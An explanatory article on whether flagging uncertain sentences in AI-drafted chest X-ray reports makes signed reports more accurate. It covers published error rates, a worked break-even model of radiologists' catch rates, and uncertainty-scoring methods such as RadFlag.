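# Flagging low-confidence sentences in AI-drafted radiology reports: does it make the signed report more accurate?

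## How an AI-drafted radiology report is made, reviewed and signed

A radiology report is a radiologist's signed description of what an X-ray or other scan shows. It enters the patient's record and guides the physicians who treat the patient. AI systems called vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, now write first drafts of these reports. The radiologist checks the draft, corrects it and signs the final report. Some hospitals already do this in routine work. Researchers have studied AI drafting most for chest X-rays.

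Most sentences in an AI-drafted report are right, and checking each one against the image takes time. One proposal is to give each sentence an uncertainty score, meant to be higher when the sentence is more likely to be wrong, and to mark the high-scoring sentences so that the radiologist checks them most carefully. The claim that the score identifies wrong sentences is often confused with the claim that radiologists who see the marks sign more accurate reports. A score could identify many wrong sentences without making the signed report more accurate, for instance if the marks draw attention away from errors in the unmarked text.

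### From image to signature

In a hypothetical case, a doctor puts a catheter into a large vein in a 68-year-old woman's neck and orders a chest X-ray to check where the tip is. The image goes to the hospital's archive, and the drafting model receives a copy.

Models differ in what else they receive. Some also take the patient's earlier images and reports. Huang and colleagues (2025), in the supplement to a *JAMA Network Open* study, describe a model whose prompt is built from the patient's clinical information. Missing inputs can cause errors. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models only a single frontal X-ray, yet some of the drafts compared the image with an earlier examination. The models learn from radiologists' reports, which often contain such comparisons.

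The model writes the report one word at a time. In the system tested in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), one component converts the X-ray into the same kind of numerical units that the language model uses for words. The model then predicts each next word from those units, a short list of detected findings and the report so far. It gives every word a probability, and some uncertainty scores are based on these probabilities.

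A full report has two main parts, the findings and the impression. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings section as covering normal and abnormal observations, including catheters and tubes, with their location, severity and change since earlier examinations. The impression is a short conclusion about what the findings probably mean. Some models draft both sections. Others, like the one in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, draft only the findings and leave the impression to the radiologist. Reports also vary widely in length. In the emergency department that Lim and colleagues studied, radiologists' reports had a median of 5 words, while drafts from Google's MedGemma, prompted only with "Describe this X-ray", had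 a median of 275.

The radiologist then opens the images next to the draft, corrects errors, adds what is missing and signs. In some departments, two people share this work. In the prospective trial reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a junior radiologist edited the AI draft, and a senior radiologist revised and finalised the report before the hospital issued it.

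### A draft with errors in it

Suppose the model produces six sentences for the patient with the catheter, five of findings and one of impression.

| | AI draft | What is on the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A right jugular catheter ends in the superior vena cava. | The same |
| 2 | The heart is mildly enlarged. | The same |
| 3 | There is a small right pleural effusion. | A moderate effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left |
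| 4 | There is consolidation in the right lower lobe. | No consolidation: the lobe is clear |
| 5 | There is no pneumothorax. | A small pneumothorax (air around the lung) at the top of the right lung |
| 6 | Impression: possible right lower lobe pneumonia. | Nothing that suggests pneumonia |
| – | (no sentence) | A 9 mm nodule in the left upper lung |

Sentence 4 describes a finding that is not in the image, and sentence 6 bases a diagnosis on it. Sentence 3 reports a real effusion but gets its side and size wrong; a wrong grade of severity would be the same kind of error. Sentence 5 is the most dangerous, because a catheter needle can puncture the lung and a pneumothorax can need urgent treatment. All four count here as wrong sentences, meaning that the image does not support them. The nodule is an omission, a finding that no sentence mentions.

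Whether an error counts as a wrong sentence or an omission depends partly on the model's writing style. Sharma and colleagues count an error as a sentence error if a reviewer can fix it by changing an existing sentence, and as an omission if the reviewer has to add one. If a model misses a pneumothorax, the error is a wrong sentence when the model habitually writes "no pneumothorax", but an omission when a terser model doesn't mention it. Only a wrong sentence can be given a confidence score.

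An AI draft can contain both correct findings and errors. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a draft that correctly reported a broken left collarbone, which the radiologist's own report had missed. The same draft also reported a left pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and cited a CT scan that the model had never received. Among the emergency patients studied by Lim and colleagues, CT scans confirmed nine cases of pneumothorax. The best model, AIRead, reported seven of them, as many as the radiologists did, while the weakest, Lingshu, reported none.

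Many papers call a wrong sentence a hallucination, but the word has no fixed meaning. Lim and colleagues use it only for content that nobody could derive from one frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image or a mention of a phone call to a physician. Only 0.3% of AIRead's reports contained a hallucination by that definition. An invented consolidation would not count, so the figure does not measure how often the drafts were wrong.

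### How often drafts are wrong

Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, who built the model they tested, give the most detailed count of errors. Nine radiologists, who did not know which reports came from the model, reviewed reports for 600 chest X-rays, three reviewers to a case. They found no error in 97.4% of the sentences in the AI drafts and 97.7% of those in the original radiologists' reports. At least one sentence error appeared in 12.3% of AI reports and 11.0% of radiologists' reports, at least one omission in 12.7% and 8.0%, and critical errors in 4.6% and 3.0%. Half of the cases came from a set that the researchers had enriched with tubes and catheters, which are hard for both the model and radiologists, so error rates might be somewhat lower in an ordinary day's work.

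The omissions matter most for flagging. The model wrote wrong sentences about as often as radiologists did, and it did worse than them almost entirely because of what it left out. An older system had the same weakness. In *MAIRA-2* (2024), a thoracic radiologist checked twenty drafts and made 25 corrections, 15 of them for omissions.

Other studies asked radiologists to judge whole reports. In Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, four radiologists said for each of 2,145 X-rays whether they would endorse a report as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, but only 29.6% of those from GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model. A systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based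 Medical Report Generation*, relays the error rates from the same study. The raters found false positives in 11.3% of AI reports against 9.7% for radiologists, and false negatives in 18.5% against 17.8%. (The review's running text gives 1,527 as the count behind the 11.3%. Its summary table gives 971 of 8,580, which is the count that fits.)

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* summarises a September 2025 study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which seven thoracic radiologists judged X-ray reports written by AI and by radiologists. They found 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports acceptable if minor revision was allowed, a difference well within chance. With no revision allowed, they accepted 66.8% and 75.7%. The model caught more of the abnormalities that needed follow-up (81.2%, against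 59.4% for radiologists) but raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% against 93.6%. The X-rays came from 1,539 people in four settings. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) notes that the comparison with radiologists left out intensive care, where images are often hardest to read.

The table sets these results beside those of Lim and colleagues and of *CXR-LLaVA*, a 2025 paper on a smaller research model.

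| Study | Acceptable unchanged: AI / radiologist | Acceptable with at most minor revision: AI / radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 79.4% / 84.5% | – |
| Hong and colleagues | 70.5% / 73.3% | – |
| Hwang's study, in AuntMinnie | 66.8% / 75.7% | 88.4% / 89.2% |
| Lim and colleagues, best model | 58.2% / 43.5% | 84.5% / 74.3% |
| Lim and colleagues, weakest model | 25.3% / 43.5% | 41.1% / 74.3% |
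| *CXR-LLaVA* | 51.3% / 54.0% | 72.7% / 84.0% |

The one row in which AI beats radiologists deserves some caution. The paper lists Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, among its author affiliations. Residents wrote most of the comparison reports, and the rest date from a national doctors' strike, when board-certified radiologists were covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. Still, the models in that study differ from each other more than any good model differs from radiologists, so AI drafts have no single error rate. Roughly a fifth to a half of drafts from the better systems need some change before a radiologist would sign them. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of their 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

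### Scores, thresholds and flags

The software flags a sentence with a visible mark if its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Many papers score confidence instead and flag sentences that fall below the threshold. In *CogRad* (2026), a sentence with a confidence under 0.5 triggers a flag on its report, and the model rewrites the whole report. Pellegrini and colleagues showed radiologists a suggestion only if the model's confidence in it exceeded 0.5. Flagging for human review uses the same kind of threshold but shows the flag to the radiologist.

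Suppose a model gives the six sentences of the invented draft uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.02 and 0.40, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5. Sentences 2, 3 and 4 get flags. Flag recall, the share of wrong sentences that are flagged, is two out of four. Flag precision, the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, is two out of three, because the sentence about the heart is right. A threshold of 0.3 would also flag the false pneumonia sentence. The false "no pneumothorax" is a confident error, a wrong sentence with a low uncertainty score. Flagging it would require a threshold below 0.02, which would flag every sentence. The nodule has no score because no sentence in the draft mentions it.

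AUROC measures how well a score ranks sentences, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented draft has four wrong sentences and two right ones, which make eight pairs of one wrong and one right sentence. The wrong sentence scores higher in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.63.

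Calibration differs from ranking. It measures how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right, so about 90% of sentences given a confidence of 90% should be correct. A well-calibrated score can still be useless for flagging. With drafts like those of Sharma and colleagues, a program could give every sentence a confidence of 97.4% and be right on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the radiologist could not use it to decide which sentences to check. Conversely, halving every well-calibrated score would preserve the ranking but make the stated probabilities wrong. Flagging depends mainly on ranking, but calibration matters when a radiologist reads the score as a probability or a hospital picks a threshold to keep risk under some limit.

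### "Possible pneumonia"

Radiologists also express uncertainty in words, but this is different from what the score measures. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which 2,066 of 14,049 findings carried a hedge such as "likely", "may" or "cannot be excluded". They had four language models compare the phrases in pairs and pick the one that conveyed more certainty that the finding was present, then converted the resulting ranking into probabilities. Six clinicians who judged 50 of the pairs agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. A sentence in which pneumonia "must be suspected" gets a probability of 0.594, and one that reports no findings suggesting pneumonia gets 0.102.

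Those numbers describe how likely the writer thinks the disease is, whereas an uncertainty score is meant to show how likely the sentence is to be wrong. If the X-ray shows a faint shadow that could be infection or collapsed lung, "possible pneumonia" is correct, and a good score for it would be low. In the invented draft, the same phrase is wrong because there is no shadow, but the hedge makes it sound careful. The sentence "There is no pneumothorax" is false, even though it has no hedge and a score of 0.02. A system that flagged every "possible" and "may" would mostly point radiologists to doubts that belong in the report.

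### Four ways to review a draft

In full review without flags, the radiologist reads the image and checks the whole draft against it. Reading the text alone is not enough, because "small right effusion" reads as smoothly as "moderate left effusion", whichever is correct. In a study by Lim and colleagues, raters gave 88.0% of Lingshu's reports good marks for clarity but judged only 41.1% clinically acceptable. The radiologist also has to search the image for findings that the draft leaves out, which the draft cannot help with.

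In full review with flags, the radiologist checks the whole draft and gives flagged sentences a second, closer look. The radiologist must still read the full image, because the flags don't mark omissions or errors the model made with high confidence. Any gain in accuracy must come from the extra look at flagged sentences, and it shrinks if the radiologist starts to assume that unflagged sentences have already been checked. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) proposes confidence as a guide that should make expert checking more efficient. But flags save time only if the radiologist spends less time on the rest of the draft.

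Flagged-only review builds that saving into the process, because the radiologist checks only the flagged sentences and accepts the others. With the threshold at 0.5, the radiologist in the example would confirm the heart size, correct the effusion and delete the consolidation. The signed report would still wrongly rule out a pneumothorax, omit the nodule, and suggest pneumonia in a lobe where it no longer describes any abnormality. (*CogRad* redrafts whole reports partly because changing one sentence can make it inconsistent with those around it.) A radiologist who opens the image to check the effusion may well notice the pneumothorax, but only by chance. Flagged-only review omits the independent reading of the whole image, which is the only step in the process that can find an omission.

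Whole-case deferral scores the uncertainty of each examination instead of each sentence. Cases with high uncertainty go to a radiologist, and the AI report stands for the rest. The radiologist reads the deferred images in full, so no report is only partly checked, but nobody reads the other images. Most of the radiologists in Hwang's survey thought the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own, which deferral does for some patients. Deferral also needs a score for the whole report, and someone has to decide what that score should predict. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* tested its report-level confidence on 50 reports, in which three raters scored every sentence. Under its strict criterion, a report was acceptable if a majority of raters gave each sentence at least 4 out of 5, so a report that left out a nodule could pass if all its sentences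 were correct.

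## How much flagging could help, worked out with numbers

Full review with flags makes the final report more accurate if the radiologist corrects more wrong sentences with flags than without them. A small mathematical model can estimate both numbers.

Let r be flag recall, and let c0 be the share of wrong sentences that the radiologist catches in a draft without flags. In a draft with flags, let cf be the share caught among the flagged wrong sentences and cu the share caught among the unflagged ones. The flagged text then contributes r·cf of all wrong sentences to the corrections, and the unflagged text contributes (1 − r)·cu. Flags help only if

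r·cf + (1 − r)·cu > c0

which is the same as

r·(cf − c0) > (1 − r)·(c0 − cu)

The left side is the gain from reading flagged sentences more carefully, and the right side is the loss from reading the rest less carefully. With a flag recall of 28%, each percentage-point drop in the detection rate for unflagged errors cancels a gain of about 2.6 points for flagged ones.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same accounting to software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. They pointed out that a reader who gets no mark from the software may behave differently from a reader who has no software, so cu may not equal c0. They also showed that better software alone cannot reduce the reader's miss rate below the rate at which the reader misjudges correctly marked cases. Here, that limit is 1 − cf, the share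 of flagged errors that the radiologist still misses.

### A draft with 40 wrong sentences in 100

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) scored each sentence by how many re-drafts of the same report supported it. On drafts from the model MedVersa, the flags caught 28% of the wrong sentences (recall), and 73% of the flagged sentences were wrong (precision). The paper puts the error rate of good drafting models at roughly 40% of sentences, though its counts for MedVersa give 522 wrong out of 1,428, or 37%. GPT-4 labelled which sentences were wrong, and its labels matched those of clinicians on 84% of a sample of 547.

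The catch rates are assumptions, picked only to make the sum concrete: c0 = 60% and cf = 90%.

Out of 100 sentences, about 15 get a flag, and 11 of those are wrong. Of the 85 without a flag, about 29 (34%) are wrong. An unflagged sentence is therefore only a little less likely to be wrong than the average sentence in the draft, for which the error rate is about 40%.

| Way of reviewing | Wrong sentences corrected | Wrong sentences left |
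|---|---|---|
| Full review without flags | 24 | 16 |
| Full review with flags, cu still 60% | 27 | 13 |
| Full review with flags, cu down to 48% | 24 | 16 |
| Full review with flags, cu down to 40% | 22 | 18 |
| Flagged-only review | 10 | 30 |

If the flags don't draw attention away from unflagged sentences, they add about three corrections. They would add only four or five if the radiologist corrected every flagged error. The gain disappears if cu, the catch rate for unflagged errors, falls from 60% to about 48%. Reviewing only the flagged sentences sets cu to zero, so it beats full review without flags only if r·cf exceeds c0. With these catch rates, flag recall would have to be above 67%.

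How far cu would fall depends on how radiologists behave, but there is reason to expect some drop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check an AI draft based on how often they believe it is wrong. A worker who underestimates the error rate stops checking sooner and lets more errors through. In the example, a missing flag justifies lowering the estimate from 40% to 34%, but a radiologist who takes it to mean "probably fine" lowers the estimate much further. Lijo tested the prediction only on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

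The 48% figure is also based on the assumption that the flagged errors are no easier to spot than the others. Suppose instead that they are obvious, and the radiologist would have caught 85% of them without flags. For the overall c0 to stay at 60%, the radiologist must catch about 50% of the other errors without flags. The flags then add only about half a correction per 100 sentences, and a further drop of two points in cu would cancel that gain. Flags on errors that radiologists tend to miss would help much more. Strigini and colleagues show the same effect in an invented example. Making the mammography software fail ten times less often on easy cancers, which were 90% of the total, lowered the readers' miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. Making the same improvement on the difficult 10% instead lowered it to 17.1%.

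### The same flags on a better draft

The drafts that Sharma and colleagues tested had errors in 2.6% of sentences, so an error rate of 40% is far too pessimistic for the best systems. Suppose instead that 5 sentences in 100 are wrong, and that the software still flags 28% of the wrong sentences and about 7% of the correct ones, the rate implied by the first example.

| | 40 wrong in 100 | 5 wrong in 100 | 2.6 wrong in 100 |
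|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences | 15.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Flagged sentences that are wrong | 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Flag precision | 73% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of unflagged sentences that are wrong | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| Extra corrections if cf = 90% and cu = c0 = 60% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Going from 40 errors to 5 only halves the number of flags, because most flags now land on right sentences. The score distinguishes wrong sentences from right ones as well as it did before. The software still flags 28% of wrong sentences and 7% of right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a sentence is wrong by about four. A flagged sentence is therefore probably wrong when the odds start at 40 to 60, but probably right when they start at 5 to 95. To bring precision back to 73% on the better draft, the software would have to flag only about 0.5% of right sentences.

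The break-even value of cu stays at 48%, because the error rate does not appear in the condition. But a cf of 90% is much harder to believe when more than four flags in five are false alarms. If radiologists tire of the false alarms and cf drops to 70%, flags break even at a cu of 56%. The baseline c0 may change too. In Lijo's model, a worker who judges the error rate accurately checks less as drafts improve, and errors get through at the same rate until the drafts are good enough for the worker to stop checking.

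When errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms, and this has happened with real reports. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, ran error-detection software on 1,000 existing reports, of which only about 1% contained an error that the software found and reviewers confirmed. The simplest version flagged 192 reports, and 6% of those flags were correct. A version that rechecked its own candidate errors flagged 88, with 16% correct, so it found about as many real errors with fewer false alarms. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists confirmed the error in 99 of 200 reports flagged by another detector. Those programs looked for mistakes in finished text rather than scoring a model's uncertainty about an image, but in both tasks, rarer errors mean that a larger share of flags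 are false alarms.

Uncertainty scores may or may not improve as the drafts do. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an error detector that worked better on larger language models, at least on factual questions. But *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes errors that come from a wrong association the model has learned. The model can make these errors confidently and consistently, and uncertainty scores detect them poorly. If better training mostly removes low-confidence errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of this kind, and flag recall will fall.

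### Omissions

The calculation so far leaves out missing findings, which get no flag, but they can be added as extra unflagged errors. In the evaluation by Sharma and colleagues, about as many AI reports had an omission as had a wrong sentence. Few had more than one of either (1.3% and 1.7%; *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, 2025), so the two kinds of error were about equally common. Flags that mark 28% of wrong sentences therefore mark only 14% of all errors. If radiologists catch omissions at the same rates as unflagged wrong sentences, the break-even cu rises from 48% to 55%. Flagging has slightly more room to help with older models. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites 0.12 to 0.13 omissions per report for Med-PaLM M, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors.

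Better scoring of sentences would not help catch findings that the draft omits, because there is no sentence to flag. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of highlighting in AI-written computer code, describes the same problem with code that the AI failed to write, and warns that users may come to trust the highlights too much. Software that checks only a report's text has the same limit, and the error categories in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* exclude findings absent from the entire report.

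The page can also draw the radiologist's eyes away from a finding that the draft omits. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of eight residents and medical students who filled in a form listing heart and lung findings. They looked mostly at the regions the form covered and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs. The small pneumothorax in the invented draft is at the top of the right lung.

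### Harmful edits and unequal errors

Rechecking a sentence can also introduce an error. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) reports an example, though the reviewer was a language model, not a person. The model reviewed another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, corrected 98 wrong ones and changed 122 right ones to wrong ones. It caught nearly half of the mistakes, but the set ended up with 24 more errors than before.

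False flags make such edits more likely, which may be the most practical reason to care about flag precision. In the 40-error draft, flags produce at most 3.4 extra corrections and about 4 false flags, so the radiologist would have to introduce errors into four out of five falsely flagged sentences to cancel the gain. In the 5-error draft, flags produce 0.4 extra corrections and 6.6 false flags, so introducing errors into one in sixteen would be enough.

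The model also weights every error equally. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists reviewed chest and abdomen reports into which researchers had inserted errors. The radiologists judged only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged to be clinically significant, and 71% of the hallucinations to be insignificant, even though the researchers had intended every inserted error to be significant. A flagging system could therefore have respectable recall while mostly catching clinically insignificant errors.

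Recall among the serious errors is what matters, and it can differ a lot from the average. In Zhang and colleagues' data, flags appeared on 54 of 141 wrong sentences about devices such as tubes and catheters, but on only 9 of 72 about the pleura, the group that includes pneumothorax. (Two column headings in their table appear to be swapped; these counts follow the paper's totals.) With a recall of 9 in 72 and the same assumed catch rates, cu can fall only to 56% before flags do harm.

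### Time

Reading the X-ray takes the same time however many flags the draft has, so flags can save time only on checking the text. Lijo shows that the part of a job a tool cannot shorten limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a radiologist spends 20 seconds on the image and 10 on the draft, eliminating the draft check would save a third of the total time.

The real share may be smaller. In the study by Khoobi and colleagues, readers given a form filled in by AI fixed their eyes on the image for 7.6 seconds per X-ray and on the report for 3.6, out of 25 seconds in all. Skipping 85% of the report would have saved about 3 seconds. Among the more experienced half of the readers, time on the image did not change significantly with the type of report. The sessions always ran in the same order on the same 35 X-rays, so practice may explain part of the readers' speed. Prose takes a little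 longer to read than a form. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, the median draft was 19 words long for MAIRA-2 and 46 for MedVersa, or about 5 and 12 seconds of reading at 240 words a minute.

Flags may also save time by reducing the attention radiologists give to unflagged sentences, which cu depends on. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays read with and without software that marks abnormalities. Where the software found nothing, reading took 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. Where it found something, reading took 18.6 seconds instead of 18.4, so there was no saving. Flags on sentences would have to work in the same way for this to apply. They may also save no time at all. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after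 a hospital introduced such software.

The best argument for reviewing only the flagged sentences is that checking good text finds very few errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a general rule that an item is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the chance that it will still be wrong after the check, plus the cost of the check divided by the cost of an error. With cu at 60%, checking the unflagged text catches one error per 5 sentences in the 40-error draft, but only one per 43 in the 5-error draft. At an assumed five seconds per sentence, catching an error takes 25 seconds in the 40-error draft and three and a half minutes in the 5-error draft. If only 29% of errors matter, catching one that does takes about 12 minutes in the 5-error draft. That is worth it for a missed pneumothorax but not for a trivial mistake.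 The radiologist has to search the whole image for omissions anyway, so comparing it with a few more sentences probably takes less than five seconds each.

### What experiments would have to measure

An experiment that reports only how many wrong sentences a score finds supplies r and leaves the rest of the condition blank. To fill it in, researchers would need to give radiologists the same kind of drafts with and without flags, at an error rate close to that of routine work, and measure:

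- the catch rate without flags (c0), split into errors that the software would have flagged and errors that it would not;
- the catch rates for flagged and unflagged errors once the flags are visible (cf and cu);
- flag recall and the share of right sentences that get a flag;
- how many omissions radiologists find in each condition;
- how many right sentences they make wrong;
- the clinical severity of the errors left in the final report;
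- the time from opening the images to signing.

These results should also be broken down by reader, because flags could raise average accuracy while making some radiologists less accurate. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini reanalysed a study of 50 readers and 180 mammograms because common ways of assessing computer aids can miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

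## How sentence uncertainty scores work and how many wrong sentences they find

Computer tests can measure two of those quantities, flag recall and the share of right sentences that get a flag, before any radiologist takes part. A model drafts reports for archived X-rays, software scores the uncertainty of every sentence, and in most tests a language model judges whether the radiologist's original report supports each sentence. The judging model's mistakes carry over into the results. Most of the tests use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports.

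A recall figure means little unless it is compared with the recall of random flagging. On average, random flags have a precision equal to the draft's error rate and a recall equal to the share of sentences flagged. For example, if 40% of sentences are wrong and software flags 20% of all sentences at random, its average recall will be 20% and its average precision 40%.

Developers have based uncertainty scores on the agreement between repeated drafts, the model's word probabilities, its internal activations, or a confidence number it writes next to each sentence.

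### Agreement between repeated drafts

A drafting model can pick its words partly at random, so it can write a different report each time it processes the same image. A finding with a clear basis in the image should appear in most of these drafts, while an invented finding may appear in only some of them.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trust It or Not*, brought this idea to radiology reports. They got their variation from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network, by leaving it on while the model wrote ten reports per image. Their software picks the report most similar to the other nine and pairs each of its sentences with the matching sentence in every other report. It then measures how close the two are in meaning. The uncertainty of sentence s is the spread of those similarities:

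u(s) = standard deviation of sim(s, s₁), …, sim(s, s₉)

The spread measures how much the agreement varies, not how strong it is, so a sentence that matched all nine other drafts equally badly would have a spread of zero and count as certain. Wang and colleagues used the scores mostly in training, giving uncertain sentences less weight, and illustrated the sentence score with an example report. They used chest X-rays and 728 CT images from a COVID-19 collection.

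RadFlag, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaced the spread with a simple count. It works in five steps:

1. The drafting model writes a candidate report at a low temperature, a setting that makes it pick the likeliest word nearly every time.
2. It writes ten more reports at a higher temperature, which lets in more chance.
3. GPT-4 compares each candidate sentence with the ten re-drafts and decides whether each one supports it completely, partially or not at all.
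4. The score E is the number of re-drafts with complete or partial support, from 0 to 10.
5. The software flags the sentence if E is below a threshold λ.

The threshold was 6 for the drafting model MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog, another drafting model. The method therefore flags a MedVersa sentence if five or fewer of the ten re-drafts support it.

Two choices in step 3 affect which errors the score can find. First, a re-draft that differs from the candidate in severity, size or location still counts as support, because high-temperature drafts often get such details wrong when the candidate has them right. But the labels used for testing treat a sentence with only partial support in the reference report as wrong. The invented draft's "small right pleural effusion" is an error by that standard, yet ten re-drafts describing a moderate left effusion could count as ten votes in its favour. Second,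 a re-draft that doesn't mention a finding counts as support for a sentence saying the finding is absent, so "There is no pneumothorax" loses a vote only when a re-draft reports a pneumothorax.

### Setting the threshold

Raising λ flags more wrong sentences but also more correct ones. RadFlag sets λ using conformal risk control, a statistical procedure that limits how often a chosen kind of mistake happens, in this case flagging a correct sentence.

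The procedure needs a calibration set, a batch of drafts with known errors. Zhang and colleagues used 300 reports, or about 2,000 sentences. For each possible threshold, L(λ) is the share of calibration sentences that are right and would get a flag. If c is the number of calibration sentences and α the limit the user wants, the procedure picks the largest threshold for which

(c + 1)/c · L(λ) + 1/(c + 1) ≤ α

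The paper prints the symbol for the smallest such threshold, but the smallest would flag nothing. The terms with c are a safety margin for the limited sample size. With 2,000 sentences, the margin is tiny, and an α of 5% allows just under 100 flags on correct sentences.

The limit then holds on average for new drafts if they come from the same mix of patients, images and model output as the calibration set. A hospital that updates its drafting model would have to recalibrate. The guarantee covers only false flags, so a score unrelated to errors would also meet it by flagging so few sentences that it caught almost no errors.

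The 5% limit, α, applies to false flags as a share of all sentences, because L(λ) is an average over right and wrong sentences together. False flags made up 3.8% of MedVersa's sentences and 4.5% of RaDialog's, both within the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe α as a cap on the proportion of right sentences that get a flag, but in their test the method flagged 6.0% of MedVersa's right sentences and 8.6% of RaDialog's. A hospital that wants to cap false alarms among right sentences would have to average over right sentences only.

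### What RadFlag's flags caught

The test covered 208 reports from each drafting model. The last two columns of the table show what the recall and precision would have been if the same number of sentences had been flagged at random.

| Drafting model | Limit α | Flag recall | Flag precision | Recall by chance | Precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 5% | 28% | 73% | 14% | 37% |
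| MedVersa | 2% | 16% | 82% | 7% | 37% |
| RaDialog | 5% | 24% | 71% | 16% | 48% |
| RaDialog | 2% | 13% | 78% | 8% | 48% |

At the 5% limit, RadFlag found twice as many wrong sentences as random flagging would on MedVersa's drafts and one and a half times as many on RaDialog's. Precision was similar for both, but the gain over random flagging was smaller on RaDialog because its drafts contained more errors.

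Beating chance is easy, though, and a much simpler rule would have done about as well as RadFlag on MedVersa's drafts. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, 77% of MedVersa's sentences about devices such as tubes and catheters were wrong, against 18% of those about the pleura. Flagging every device sentence, without any re-drafts, would have had a recall of 27% at a precision of 77%. On RaDialog's drafts, the same rule would have been clearly worse than RadFlag, with a recall of 16% at a precision of 70%. Using the rule requires knowing beforehand that the model is often wrong about devices, but a calibration set shows that too.

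Ranking MedVersa's sentences only by the error rate of their topic gives an AUROC of about 0.70. An uncertainty score has to exceed that figure to show that it detects much about the individual image.

Within each topic, the sentences RadFlag flags are still more likely to be wrong than those it doesn't. The odds of an error were about 1.8 times as high for flagged sentences as for unflagged ones when the topic was devices, and about 6 times as high when it was the pleura. Flags on pleural sentences are rare but deserve attention, although the pleural estimate comes from only 16 flags. The paper suggests a separate threshold for each topic, which would let the software flag more pleural sentences.

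The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flags averaged 4.2 wrong sentences, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. The number of flags could therefore help to choose cases for whole-case deferral, though 1.9 errors per accepted report is still far too many to sign unread. Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged sentences automatically, but this hardly changed the reports' scores, partly because it also removed some correct sentences.

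### Counting which findings recur

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to do without the large language model in the middle. Their method, developed mainly at Boston University, uses RadGraph, a smaller program that extracts the clinical terms from a report. RadGraph gives each term a label: anatomy, or an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. If g(s) is the set of labelled terms in a sentence and g(rₜ) the set in re-draft t, the uncertainty over T re-drafts is

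U(s) = (1/T) · Σ (1 − |g(s) ∩ g(rₜ)| / |g(s)|)

A sentence's uncertainty score is the share of its terms missing from a re-draft, averaged across the re-drafts. The test used ten re-drafts, and a related score for whole reports stopped improving after about seven.

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "There is consolidation in the right lower lobe" and RadGraph extracts four terms from it: consolidation (present), right, lower and lobe. A re-draft with the sentence "The right lower lobe is clear" is missing only the first term, so it counts as 0.25 in the average. Even if all ten re-drafts contained that contradictory sentence, the original would score only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

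Matching single terms against a whole report can also miss a change of side. If a re-draft moves the effusion from right to left, the word "right" can still match the sentence about the right jugular catheter. Negative sentences have the opposite problem from the one in RadFlag. A re-draft that doesn't mention pneumothorax lacks the term "pneumothorax (absent)", which makes a correct "no pneumothorax" look less certain.

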